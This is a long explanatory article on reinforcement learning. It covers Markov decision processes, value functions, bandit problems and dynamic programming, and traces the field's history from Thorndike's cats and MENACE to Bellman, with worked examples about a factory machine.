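# Reinforcement learning: maximising cumulative reward by trial and error, and its links to control theory and operations research

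## The problem: choosing actions to make a sum of rewards large

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by acting and observing what follows, to make the sum of its rewards large. It is a branch of machine learning, and its name refers to both the problem and the methods that solve it. Two older fields work on nearly the same problem. Control theory deals with steering physical systems such as aircraft, robots and chemical plants. Operations research deals with decisions in organisations, such as how much stock to order or when to replace equipment. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared task of reinforcement learning and control as choosing actions in sequence to make a changing system behave in a desired way.

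### Once round the loop

The agent is the part that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. This repeats, perhaps without end. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a retailer whose software checks the stock every midnight and decides how many units to order. The stock level is the state and the order is the action; the reward could be the day's sales less the costs of ordering and storage.

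The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually count as part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot, and so does the calculation of the reward.

A smaller example is a factory machine that is either good or worn. At each step, its owner either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
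| good | run | 10 | good or worn, each with probability 0.5 |
| good | repair | −5 | good |
| worn | run | 0 | worn |
| worn | repair | −5 | good |

These four rows describe a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $r_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows it. The last two parts of an MDP are then

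$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a), \qquad r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_{t+1} \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever is random.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption in the first formula that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The description of the state must therefore include anything from the past that affects those chances. If the machine became more likely to wear out with every run since its last repair, "good" would no longer be a sufficient description, and the state would have to include the number of runs since that repair.

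The reward is always a single number. It may arrive only at the end, for success or failure, or at every moment, as when an engineer subtracts reward for the energy a robot uses. A designer with several aims has to combine them into one number, for instance as a weighted sum. Puterman and Chan imagine a fantasy game in which an action brings a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The player must put a number on each item and then be indifferent between any two collections with the same total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the substantive claim that every goal can be expressed with a reward of this kind.

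### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its general form it gives a probability for each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t=a \mid s_t=s).$$

For the problems here, letting the choice depend on the whole history brings no advantage. Puterman and Chan note that, under several common objectives, some fixed rule that uses no randomness and depends only on the present state does as well as any policy that uses the history. The owner of the machine therefore has only four policies to compare, since each of the two states allows two actions. With two actions in each of 30 states, the owner would have more than a billion.

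To compare policies one needs a measure of success over time. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In the machine example it is 0.5, so a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes from the next action, 5 if it comes one step later, and 2.5 a step after that. Suppose the machine survives its first run, wears out in the second, and the owner keeps running it. The rewards are then 10, 10, 0, 0 and so on, and the return is $10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$.

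The computer scientist Andrew Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting is used because it is mathematically the simplest way to handle an interaction with no limit on its length. Without it, two policies that both earn something for ever would both have an infinite return, so we could not rank them by return. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and no reward above 10, the machine's return can never exceed $10/(1-0.5) = 20$. Where each attempt is sure to end, as in a board game, $\gamma$ can be 1. The example uses 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short, but most applications without an end use a factor much closer to 1.

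Because the machine wears out at random, the same policy can produce different returns. The value function averages over them. It gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,].$$

Under the policy of always running the machine, a worn machine has value 0, because it stays worn and earns nothing. A good machine is still good after $k$ runs with probability $0.5^k$, and the discount multiplies that step's reward by another $0.5^k$. A good machine's value is therefore $10 \times (1 + 0.25 + 0.25^2 + \dots) = 10/0.75$, or about 13.33.

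A Q-value attaches the same quantity to a state and an action together. The agent takes action $a$ now, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,].$$

This makes it possible to ask whether a single departure from the policy would increase the total reward. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote the largest values that any policy can achieve. Barto points out that an agent that knows $Q^*$ need only pick the action with the highest value, whereas one that knows $V^*$ also needs a model of the environment to work out where each action is likely to lead. Values also satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the next reward and the values of the states that may follow.

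An agent that counts only the next reward ($\gamma = 0$) never repairs the machine. It runs a good machine because running gives 10 and repairing gives −5, and it runs a worn one because 0 is still better than −5. Starting from a good machine, it receives the reward of 10 twice on average, then nothing forever. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ has a harder choice, because it must weigh the immediate −5 for repairing against all the later rewards from the repaired machine, which may soon wear out again.

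### One problem in three vocabularies

Control engineers and operations researchers would recognise all of this under other names. The table draws on Vernade and colleagues' list of correspondences with control and a similar list by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas (2018) in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It also draws on work from operations research by Puterman and Chan, and by Warren Powell (2019) in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*.

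| Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Operations research |
|---|---|---|
| agent | controller | decision maker |
| environment | plant or system | system |
| time step | time step | decision epoch |
| state, $s$ | state, $x$ | state, $s$ |
| action, $a$ | control input, $u$ | action, $a$, or decision, $x$ |
| reward, to maximise | cost, to minimise | reward, or cost as a negative reward |
| policy, $\pi$ | control law | policy, contingency plan or strategy |
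| value function, $V$ | cost-to-go, $J$ | value function, $V$ |
| Q-value | Q-factor | Q-factor |
| transition probabilities, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | dynamics, $f$, with a disturbance, $w$ | transition probabilities, or a transition function with outside information, $W$ |

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. In control, the cost is usually zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, so minimising it means reaching the target and staying there. The notation causes more confusion than the change of sign, because the same letter can have different meanings. In reinforcement learning, $J$ often stands for an objective to maximise, while in control it is a cost to minimise. Similarly, $x$ is the state in control but the decision in mathematical programming, the branch of operations research that optimises under constraints. Powell, in *Notational conflicts in the RL literature*, calls the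 situation a mess and urges everyone to write $s$ for the state.

Powell also has an objection to the MDP that goes beyond letters. The usual definition lists states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and leaves out any statement of what to optimise. Worse, in his view, one can hardly ever compute the probabilities. For a stock of goods, a control engineer would write the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ x_t + u_t - w_{t+1}\},$$

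where $x_t$ is the stock, $u_t$ the order and $w_{t+1}$ the random demand. A programmer can type that in directly and simulate it by drawing a demand. To fill in $p(s' \mid s,a)$ instead, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the demands that lead from each stock level to each other one, for every possible order.

The two forms describe the same process. For the machine, $w$ could be a coin toss that decides whether a run wears it out, which would produce the four-row table. So the complaint is about which form is useful. It matters little for a machine with two states, but a great deal for a company that must track thousands of products. Researchers in reinforcement learning often avoid the difficulty without saying so. As Powell observes, they state the problem with $p$ and then write software that simulates $f$.

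### Why the problem is hard

When rewards come late, it is difficult to tell which action earned them. A chess player may win because of a move made thirty turns earlier. Barto uses the standard name for the problem of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it, the credit-assignment problem. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a small game in which an agent collects prizes and can suffer damage, which it repairs by visiting one particular place. Such visits seem useless until the agent has learned that damage is bad. The agent starts with no concept of damage, knowing only that there are 250 states and four actions, so it has to discover this by chance while collecting prizes.

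Actions also determine what the agent observes, so a bad policy can prevent the agent from finding evidence that the policy is bad. An owner who always runs the machine has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of still having a good one after ten runs. Once the machine wears out, it earns nothing, and the owner can't learn what a repaired one would earn by continuing to run it.

The model consists of the transition probabilities and the rewards. An owner who has the four-row table can solve the problem by calculation, which may be long but requires no experience of the machine. Bertsekas's list translates "planning" as solving the problem with a known mathematical model and "learning" as solving it without one. An owner without the table has to discover from experience that a run pays 10 and that it wears the machine half the time. One run that ends in a worn machine is weak evidence about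 the probability of wear, since it is consistent with 0.5 and fits 0.9 even better.

Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, avoids most of this because someone supplies the right answers. The learner receives inputs paired with correct outputs, such as images of letters with their names, and has to predict the outputs for similar new inputs. For the machine, a supervisor would list the correct action for each state, and the learner would only have to reproduce the list. A reward carries less information, because it shows how well the chosen action turned out but not whether another would have done better.

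Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two with someone walking around to find a good mobile phone signal. Each reading rates the current spot without showing which way to go. The walker chooses which places to test, aiming to find the place $x^*$ where the signal strength $R(x)$ is greatest. In supervised learning, the examples come from a fixed source, and the aim is to predict well across all of them. The walker's error could be defined as $R(x^*) - R(x)$, the signal lost by standing at $x$ instead of $x^*$, but computing it requires knowing $x^*$, which is what the walker is trying to find.

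Any supervised learning task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by giving a higher reward for a smaller error, though this discards information and makes the task harder. Barto and Dietterich find no general way to do the reverse. They attribute the difficulty to what the learner is looking for. A person looking for Adam Smith in a telephone directory can stop on seeing the name, but a learner looking for the best action can recognise it only by comparing it with the others. The learner therefore has to try some of the worse actions too, which researchers call exploration.

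## Trial and error in animals, early machines and statistics, 1898 to 1985

### Thorndike's cats

Psychologists measured trial-and-error learning half a century before engineers tried to build it into machines. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike published his first study of the subject in June 1898. According to Clark (2019), he aimed to trace the origins of human mental faculties in other animals.

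Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes about 20 inches long and put food outside. In one box, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor, and a cat could release the door by clawing, biting or rubbing against it. A cat new to the box clawed and squeezed at everything until it happened to catch the loop. Thorndike timed each escape and later put the cat back. *Animal intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) gives one cat's times over 24 trials. It took 160 seconds to escape on the first trial, 30 on the second and 90 on the third. From the fifth trial on it never needed more than 30 seconds, and from the sixteenth never more than 10. Thorndike attributed the early fluctuations to chance, since the first few escapes might all be accidents, and looked at the general slope.

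The successful act didn't need a logical connection to the door. Thorndike opened another box whenever the cat inside licked itself, and cats quickly learned to lick themselves as soon as he put them in. But the act had to occur by chance at least once. When he hung the loop outside the bars, four out of five cats failed.

Thorndike drew the law of effect from such results. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely to if discomfort does. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. This definition is nearly circular, because we find out what satisfies a cat by seeing what it works for. The law could still be proved wrong, because it implies that food a cat seeks in one box should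 strengthen a different act in another.

Thorndike argued against the rival explanation of habit, in which practice alone strengthens whatever an animal does most. He pointed out that animals often repeat a useless act many times before trying something else. If a cat pushed at the bars six times before pulling the loop once, practice alone would strengthen the pushing more, and the cat would get worse at escaping.

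Two of Thorndike's qualifications matter for later work. First, delay weakens the effect. He expected a cat to learn quickly if the door opened one second after the cat turned a button, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open. Second, what satisfies an animal may be bad for it. His human examples included overeating and drunkenness.

### Rewards for machines

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a machine with one input for pleasure and another for pain. Its table of instructions starts out incomplete. When the machine reaches a situation the table does not cover, it picks an action at random and enters it in the table provisionally. A pain signal cancels all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent, including any that had nothing to do with the result.

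Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence research, built a learning machine with his fellow student Dean Edmonds in the summer of 1951. As Akst (2019) recounts in *Machine, Learning, 1951*, it had 40 artificial neurons and used lights to represent rats learning a maze. Each neuron had a knob that set its probability of passing on a signal. After a neuron fired, a capacitor held a trace of the firing for a few seconds. A reward drove a chain linked to all 40 knobs, but a magnetic clutch let the chain turn only the knobs of neurons that had just fired. The capacitor thus implemented the condition in Thorndike's law that the reward closely follow the action. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, Minsky recalled that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had inspired his theories of reinforcement. He also recalled that the machine went missing after he lent it to students at Dartmouth.

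In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, out of matchboxes. It plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moves first. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes it in enough detail for anyone to build one.

The machine has a box for every position in which it has a choice, with the position drawn on the front. Rotations and reflections of the board count as the same position. Michie counted 287 boxes, while Chalkdust's *Menace* gives 304. The larger number is right if finished games and the forced ninth move are excluded: there is 1 position before the machine's first move, 12 before its second, 108 before its third and 183 before its fourth. Each square of the board has a colour, and each box starts with beads in the colours of the empty squares, using only one colour where several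 squares are equivalent by symmetry. The number of beads depends on the stage of the game.

| Machine's move | Squares already filled | Beads of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 4 |
| second | 2 | 3 |
| third | 4 | 2 |
| fourth | 6 | 1 |

The opening box therefore holds four white beads for a corner, four lilac for the middle of a side and four gold for the centre. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front catches one bead, and its colour determines the move. The operator leaves the box open, with that bead apart from the rest, until the game ends. After a loss, the operator removes the selected bead from every open box. After a draw, the operator puts each selected bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

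The machine starts with a 4 in 12 chance of opening in a corner. If it does so and loses, the chance falls to 3 in 11, or 27%. If it wins, the chance rises to 7 in 15, or 47%. In a fourth-move box with three colours, the chance of the chosen move also starts at one in three, but a loss reduces it to zero and a win raises it to 4 in 6. Michie intended outcomes to affect later moves more because he reasoned, as Thorndike had from animals, that a recent choice probably contributed more to the outcome.

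Michie also simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, at about one game a second. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games. Against an opponent that moved at random, neither of two runs reached faultless play. Michie blamed rewards and punishments so strong that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions". The matchboxes can fail in the same way, because once a box loses its last bead of a colour, the machine never tries that move from that position again, even if the move is good. In a later version of the program, Michie judged each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as a reward for a side that usually lost and as a punishment for one that usually won.

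### Samuel's checkers program

Checkers has far too many positions to give each one its own box, so the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel had his program calculate a score for each position from a few of its features. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) used a weighted sum of 16 features, such as mobility, which the program picked from a list of 38, plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces. To choose a move, the program searched at least three moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked back to a "backed-up" score for the present position, assuming that each side would pick what was best for itself.

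For learning, the program compared two of its own scores:

$$\delta = \text{backed-up score now} - \text{score saved at the previous turn}.$$

A positive $\delta$ suggests that the earlier position was better than its score, so features that counted in its favour should get more weight and those that counted against it less. If $\delta$ is negative, the weights should change in the opposite direction. The program could therefore learn from single moves before the game ended, by using later, better-informed estimates to correct earlier ones.

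Samuel tested progress by having a learning version of his program play a version that kept its weights fixed during each game. In the first 28 games the learner won 16 and lost 12, and the features it weighted most changed erratically. After Samuel made several repairs to the method, it won 18 of another 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, but the learning had clearly become steadier. A program could learn to play better than its programmer after eight or ten hours of machine time.

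Samuel also had to stop the program from meeting its target in useless ways. It could make $\delta$ zero for ever by scoring positions on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the term for pieces so that learning could not alter it. If he had given that term the wrong sign, he observed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. With two kings against one, almost any move keeps the win available, so the scores gave the program little guidance on how to finish the game. Samuel therefore reduced a position's score slightly for each move needed to reach it, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. A discount factor below 1 has the same effect.

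### Dividing the credit

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, named the credit-assignment problem. He asked whether, if a million decisions went into a win at chess, each should get a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only where the decisions were sufficiently independent, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He cited Richard Friedberg's system for writing 64-instruction computer programs, which rewarded the individual instructions in successful programs. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is good or bad only in combination with others, so its average record is a poor guide to its value.

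MENACE has the same weakness in a milder form. If the machine makes a bad move and wins because its opponent doesn't notice, the win still adds three beads for that move. Only further games can correct this, but the game is small enough to play as many as are needed. Giving more weight to late moves helps when they decide the game, but it credits the wrong moves when the game is decided in the opening.

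Samuel had trouble assigning credit even though his program learned move by move. He had told it to ignore small values of $\delta$, so credit went to positions that allowed spectacular moves and not to the earlier positions that had set up those moves. He then extended the comparison back over more moves until $\delta$ was large enough to count. This helped, but he conceded that credit could now go too far back, and that he knew no precise way to assign it.

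Minsky suggested rewarding intermediate goals. A machine could also learn which signals tended to come before rewards and treat those signals as rewards. It would then not have to wait for a trainer's verdict, but Minsky saw a danger that its values might drift away from anything useful.

### Choosing between unknown options

Minsky also mentioned, but did not try to answer, the question of how often a learner should depart from what looks like the best choice in order to gain information. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration, which is gathering information, and exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best. Barto notes that control engineers know it as the conflict between control and identification, and the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum built his theory of dual control around it in 1960.

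Statisticians had isolated the question by studying problems without delayed effects. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", an agent chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. At each step the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The choice gives the agent information but doesn't change the rewards available from any arm later, so the environment has a single state.

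In 1933 William Thompson of Yale University proposed a rule for choosing between options, with medical treatments in mind. Under this rule, a doctor gives each treatment with a probability equal to the probability, on present evidence, that it is the best one. Suppose treatments A and B have unknown cure rates $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and that at the start every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

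- The first patient gets A or B with probability 1/2 each. Say it is A, and the patient recovers. The probability density of $\theta_A$ changes from 1 to $2\theta_A$, which makes $\Pr(\theta_A > \theta_B) = \int_0^1 \theta \cdot 2\theta \, d\theta = 2/3$.
- The second patient therefore gets A with probability 2/3. Say it is A again, and this time it fails. One success and one failure make the density $6\theta_A(1-\theta_A)$, and the probability that A is better returns to 1/2.
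- The third patient gets B, say, and B fails. The probability that A is better is now 0.7, so the fourth patient gets A with that probability.

A computer can follow the rule without calculating these integrals. It draws one random value of each $\theta$ from its current distribution and picks the treatment with the highest draw. This method is now called Thompson sampling. As evidence accumulates, the draws for a poor treatment are rarely the highest, so exploration declines without a preset schedule.

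Thompson did not prove that his rule did well in the long run. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins asked what any rule could guarantee. He first examined a simple rule that stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure. With two arms that succeed 70% and 30% of the time, this rule spends 70% of its steps on the better arm and succeeds 58% of the time. That beats the 50% from choosing at random, but its success rate never improves. Robbins then gave a rule that reaches 70% in the long run. It plays whichever arm has the better record, except at certain prearranged steps when it must try a particular arm. These steps continue forever, so no arm is abandoned because of early bad luck, but they become so rare that the average loss they cause per step approaches zero.

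The cost of learning is called regret: the reward that an agent expects to lose over $n$ steps by not always playing the best arm. If arm $a$ pays $\Delta_a$ less than the best arm on average, and the agent plays it $N_a(n)$ times, then

$$R_n = \sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(n)].$$

For the stay-or-switch rule, regret grows by 0.12 at every step. Robbins's second rule makes $R_n/n$ shrink to zero, which leaves open how slowly $R_n$ itself can grow. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins answered this in 1985. They considered rules that do well whatever the arms are like, in the sense that regret always grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$. Without such a condition, the rule "always play A" would have no regret whenever A happened to be best. For every rule that meets it,

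$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{R_n}{\ln n} \ \ge \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\Delta_a}{d(a,*)},$$

where $d(a,*)$ measures how easily data from arm $a$ can be told apart from data from the best arm. For arms that succeed with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$.

The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an arm too early. After $m$ tries, an excellent arm looks as bad as arm $a$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-m\,d}$. Dropping it by mistake could lose an amount of reward proportional to $n$. To keep that expected loss small, the probability must be about $1/n$ or less, so $m$ must be at least about $\ln n / d$. For arms with success rates of 70% and 30%, $d$ is 0.339, and a run of a million steps requires about 41 tries of the worse arm. With rates of 60% and 50%, it requires about 677. Each try of the worse arm loses less reward when the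 arms are close, but the total regret is about four times as large. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that attain the bound, and in 2012 Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved that Thompson's rule attains it too when rewards are successes or failures.

### The Gittins index

John Gittins, a British statistician, took a different measure of success. In work with David Jones published in 1974, and in a fuller paper of 1979, he looked for the policy with the largest expected discounted return, given initial probabilities for what each arm might be like. Computing it directly seems impossible, because the state must include everything known about every arm. Ten arms with 100 possible states of knowledge each have $100^{10}$ combinations. Gittins showed that the problem splits into ten separate ones. For each arm alone, compute

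$$\nu(x) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\middle|\, x\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t \,\middle|\, x\right]},$$

where $x$ is the arm's present state and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop playing it. The index is the best reward per unit of discounted time that the arm offers to someone free to stop. The optimal policy is to play the arm with the highest index at every step.

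Suppose an arm gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The sensible stopping rule is to play once, then continue for ever if the reward is 1 and stop if it is 0. The expected discounted reward is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and the expected discounted time is $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, so the index is $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. The agent should therefore try this arm even if another is certain to give 0.6 each time, although one play of the unknown arm gives only 0.5 on average. The difference between 0.67 and 0.5 is the value of the information. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the index rises to 0.91, because later rewards count for more and the agent gains more from what it learns.

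In 1992, Richard Weber gave a short argument for why the index is optimal. Each arm charges a fee per play, initially equal to its index, the fee at which a player free to stop would just break even. If the index later falls below the fee, the fee drops to match and never rises again. No policy can then make a profit on average, so its expected reward can't exceed the expected fees. Because each arm's fees never rise and early payments count most, a player pays the largest discounted total by always choosing the arm with the highest fee. Playing the arm with the highest index does this. It also breaks even on average, because the player never leaves an arm whose index is above its fee. Its expected reward therefore equals the largest expected total of fees, which no policy's expected reward can exceed.

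The proof assumes independent arms, one play at a time, no penalty for switching, and a constant discount factor over an unlimited future. It also assumes that an arm changes only when the agent plays it. Even under these conditions, an agent that follows the index may settle permanently on a worse arm after some early bad luck, because discounting can make further tests not worthwhile. Such a policy does not satisfy Lai and Robbins's condition. Which standard is better depends on whether distant rewards should count for less.

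The factory machine that is either good or worn violates the requirement that unused arms stay unchanged. If its owner treated running and repairing as two arms, the owner would record each repair as −5 and each run as 10 or 0, and would conclude that repairs are never worthwhile. Any benefit from a repair appears later, in the record for running. Rewarding whole sequences of actions, as MENACE does, could reveal that benefit, but the factory's work has no end point at which to hand out beads. Samuel's comparison of successive scores doesn't need an end point, but it relied on known rules for looking ahead and on a measure of progress that he had fixed by hand. Temporal-difference learning turned such comparisons into a general method only in the 1980s.

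## Operations research and dynamic programming, 1946 to 1970

Between about 1940 and 1960, engineers, economists and mathematicians worked out how to calculate the best policy from a known model, such as the four-row table for the factory machine. Many were managing supplies such as water behind a dam or spare parts in a warehouse.

### Reservoirs and warehouses

Coal was scarce in France at the start of the Second World War, and hydroelectric power could replace some of it. Pierre Massé, an engineer at power stations in the Pyrenees, wanted a rule for how much water to release each month. Releasing water saved coal immediately, whereas holding it back might save coal later but would waste the water if rain then overfilled the reservoir. The choice was hardest at the end of summer, because three autumns in four were wet.

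In *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, Klein (2007) describes Massé's rule, which was to keep releasing water as long as the next unit would save more coal now than it could be expected to save later. Suppose a unit saves 1 kg of coal if released now. If held back, it saves 3 kg in a dry autumn, which has a probability of 0.25, and nothing in a wet one. Its expected saving is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 kg, so the manager should release it. If it would save 5 kg in a dry autumn, its expected saving would be 1.25 kg, and the manager should keep it.

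The value of stored water many months ahead was hard to find because it depends on what later managers will do. Massé assumed a value for the water left at some distant date and worked backwards month by month. The assumed value mattered less the further back he went. He published the method in 1944 and expanded it into a two-volume book in 1946. Aam and Gjelsvik (2018) call it the water value method, describe it as a fundamental tool for planning hydroelectric power, and note that it is older than formal dynamic programming.

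In *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), Arrow, Harris and Marschak regretted that they had learned of Massé's work only after finishing their own. They had met in the summer of 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation of the US Air Force, to study stocks of supplies for the Navy. Klein cites a 1953 estimate that the Navy had to keep records on more than three million different items.

They began with the case of known, steady demand. Large orders cost more to store, while small orders mean paying the handling cost more often. If handling an order costs $K$, demand is $x$ units a month, and storing one unit for a month costs $h$, the cheapest order size is $\sqrt{2Kx/h}$. With $K=50$, $x=100$ and $h=1$, that is 100 units, or one month's supply.

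When demand is uncertain, deciding how much to stock requires an estimate of what running out would cost. Suppose a spare part costs 10 to buy and store for a period, has no value afterwards, and saves the organisation 1,000 if it is needed. Another spare is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it exceeds 1%. Earlier writers had chosen an acceptable chance of running out without estimating this cost. Arrow and colleagues objected that such a choice already implies a judgement about how much harm a shortage does. In this example, choosing 1% amounts to valuing a shortage at a loss of 1,000.

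They took the penalty as given, and admitted that outside commerce one could estimate it only roughly. For a business, they suggested letting unmet demand reduce the number of future customers, so that the damage would appear as lost sales and no separate penalty would be needed. They also considered a depot whose manager cannot see how a shortage affects the rest of the organisation. Headquarters can then set internal prices so that the depot does what is best for the whole organisation by maximising its own revenue.

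### The Bellman equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman saw that many such problems had the same form. He worked at RAND in the summers from 1948 and full-time from 1952. *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007) reports that his early applications included the allocation of scarce material for atomic bombs. The Air Force wanted rules for what to do, and Bellman found that solving directly for the best set of rules, or policy, was often easier than solving for the best total. He called his approach dynamic programming, using "programming" to mean planning, and published a book on it in 1957.

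The central equation follows from the definition of the return. Taking the first reward out of the sum leaves the next step's return, multiplied by the discount factor:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,(r_{t+2} + \gamma r_{t+3} + \dots) = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

Now average both sides over everything random, starting from state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. The left side becomes $V^\pi(s)$. On the right, the first term becomes the expected reward. By the Markov assumption, the expected return after reaching $s'$ depends only on $s'$, so it is $V^\pi(s')$. This gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

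$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

If the owner always runs the machine, a worn machine has value 0, and the value of a good one satisfies $V = 10 + 0.5\,(0.5\,V + 0.5 \times 0)$. This gives $V = 13.33$, which matches the infinite series summed earlier.

The best achievable values satisfy a similar equation, with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

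$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

Bellman justified this step with his principle of optimality. Whatever the first action is, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. If it weren't, replacing it with something better would increase the total. In *A Study of some Early Investigations into Controlled Stochastic Processes*, Girlich also finds a principle of this kind in Massé's 1946 book.

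Writing $g$ and $w$ for the best values of a good and a worn machine, the equations for the example are

$$g = \max\{10 + 0.25g + 0.25w,\ -5 + 0.5g\}, \qquad w = \max\{0.5w,\ -5 + 0.5g\}.$$

In each pair, the first expression is for running and the second for repairing. These would be two ordinary linear equations without the maxima, which require finding the best action while solving for the values.

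### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of every state, puts the guesses into the right side of the equation, and uses the results as the new guesses. One pass through all the states is called a sweep. Starting from zero, the machine's values change as follows.

| Sweep | Good | Worn | Best action when worn | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | | 14 |
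| 1 | 10 | 0 | run | 4 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0 | either | 2 |
| 3 | 13.125 | 1.25 | repair | 0.875 |
| 4 | 13.594 | 1.563 | repair | 0.438 |
| 5 | 13.789 | 1.797 | repair | 0.211 |
| limit | 14 | 2 | repair | 0 |

The row of values after $k$ sweeps also gives the best expected returns with $k$ steps left. With one step left, a repair costs 5 and brings no reward. With two, it costs 5 and allows one run with a discounted reward of 5, so the owner breaks even. With three steps left, repairing is better.

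The method converges because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Take two sets of guesses that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same for both sets, and the averages over next states differ by at most $\varepsilon$. After discounting, the results for that action differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. If this is true for every action, it is also true for the maximum. Now let one of the two sets be the correct values, which a sweep leaves unchanged. The other set must get closer to them:

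$$\max_s |V_{k}(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma^k \max_s |V_0(s) - V^*(s)|.$$

The number of sweeps needed to guarantee a given reduction in error therefore depends on the discount factor. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 10 sweeps with $\gamma = 0.5$, but may take 688 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The user can tell when to stop without knowing the correct values, because the remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the last sweep. For $\gamma = 0.5$, that factor is 1.

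Lloyd Shapley had used the same argument in 1953 for a harder problem, in which two players with opposed interests act at the same time and their joint choice determines both the payoff and the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that it has an equilibrium in which each player's rule depends only on the present state. He had no discount factor, but assumed that play stops after each round with a probability of at least $s$. If no payoff is larger than $M$, the expected total is then at most

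$$M + (1-s)M + (1-s)^2M + \dots = M/s,$$

as the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* set out. The chance of continuing, $1-s$, does the work of $\gamma$. If one of the players never has a choice, the game is an MDP and Shapley's procedure is value iteration, though researchers noticed this only later.

### Policy iteration and the Sears catalogue

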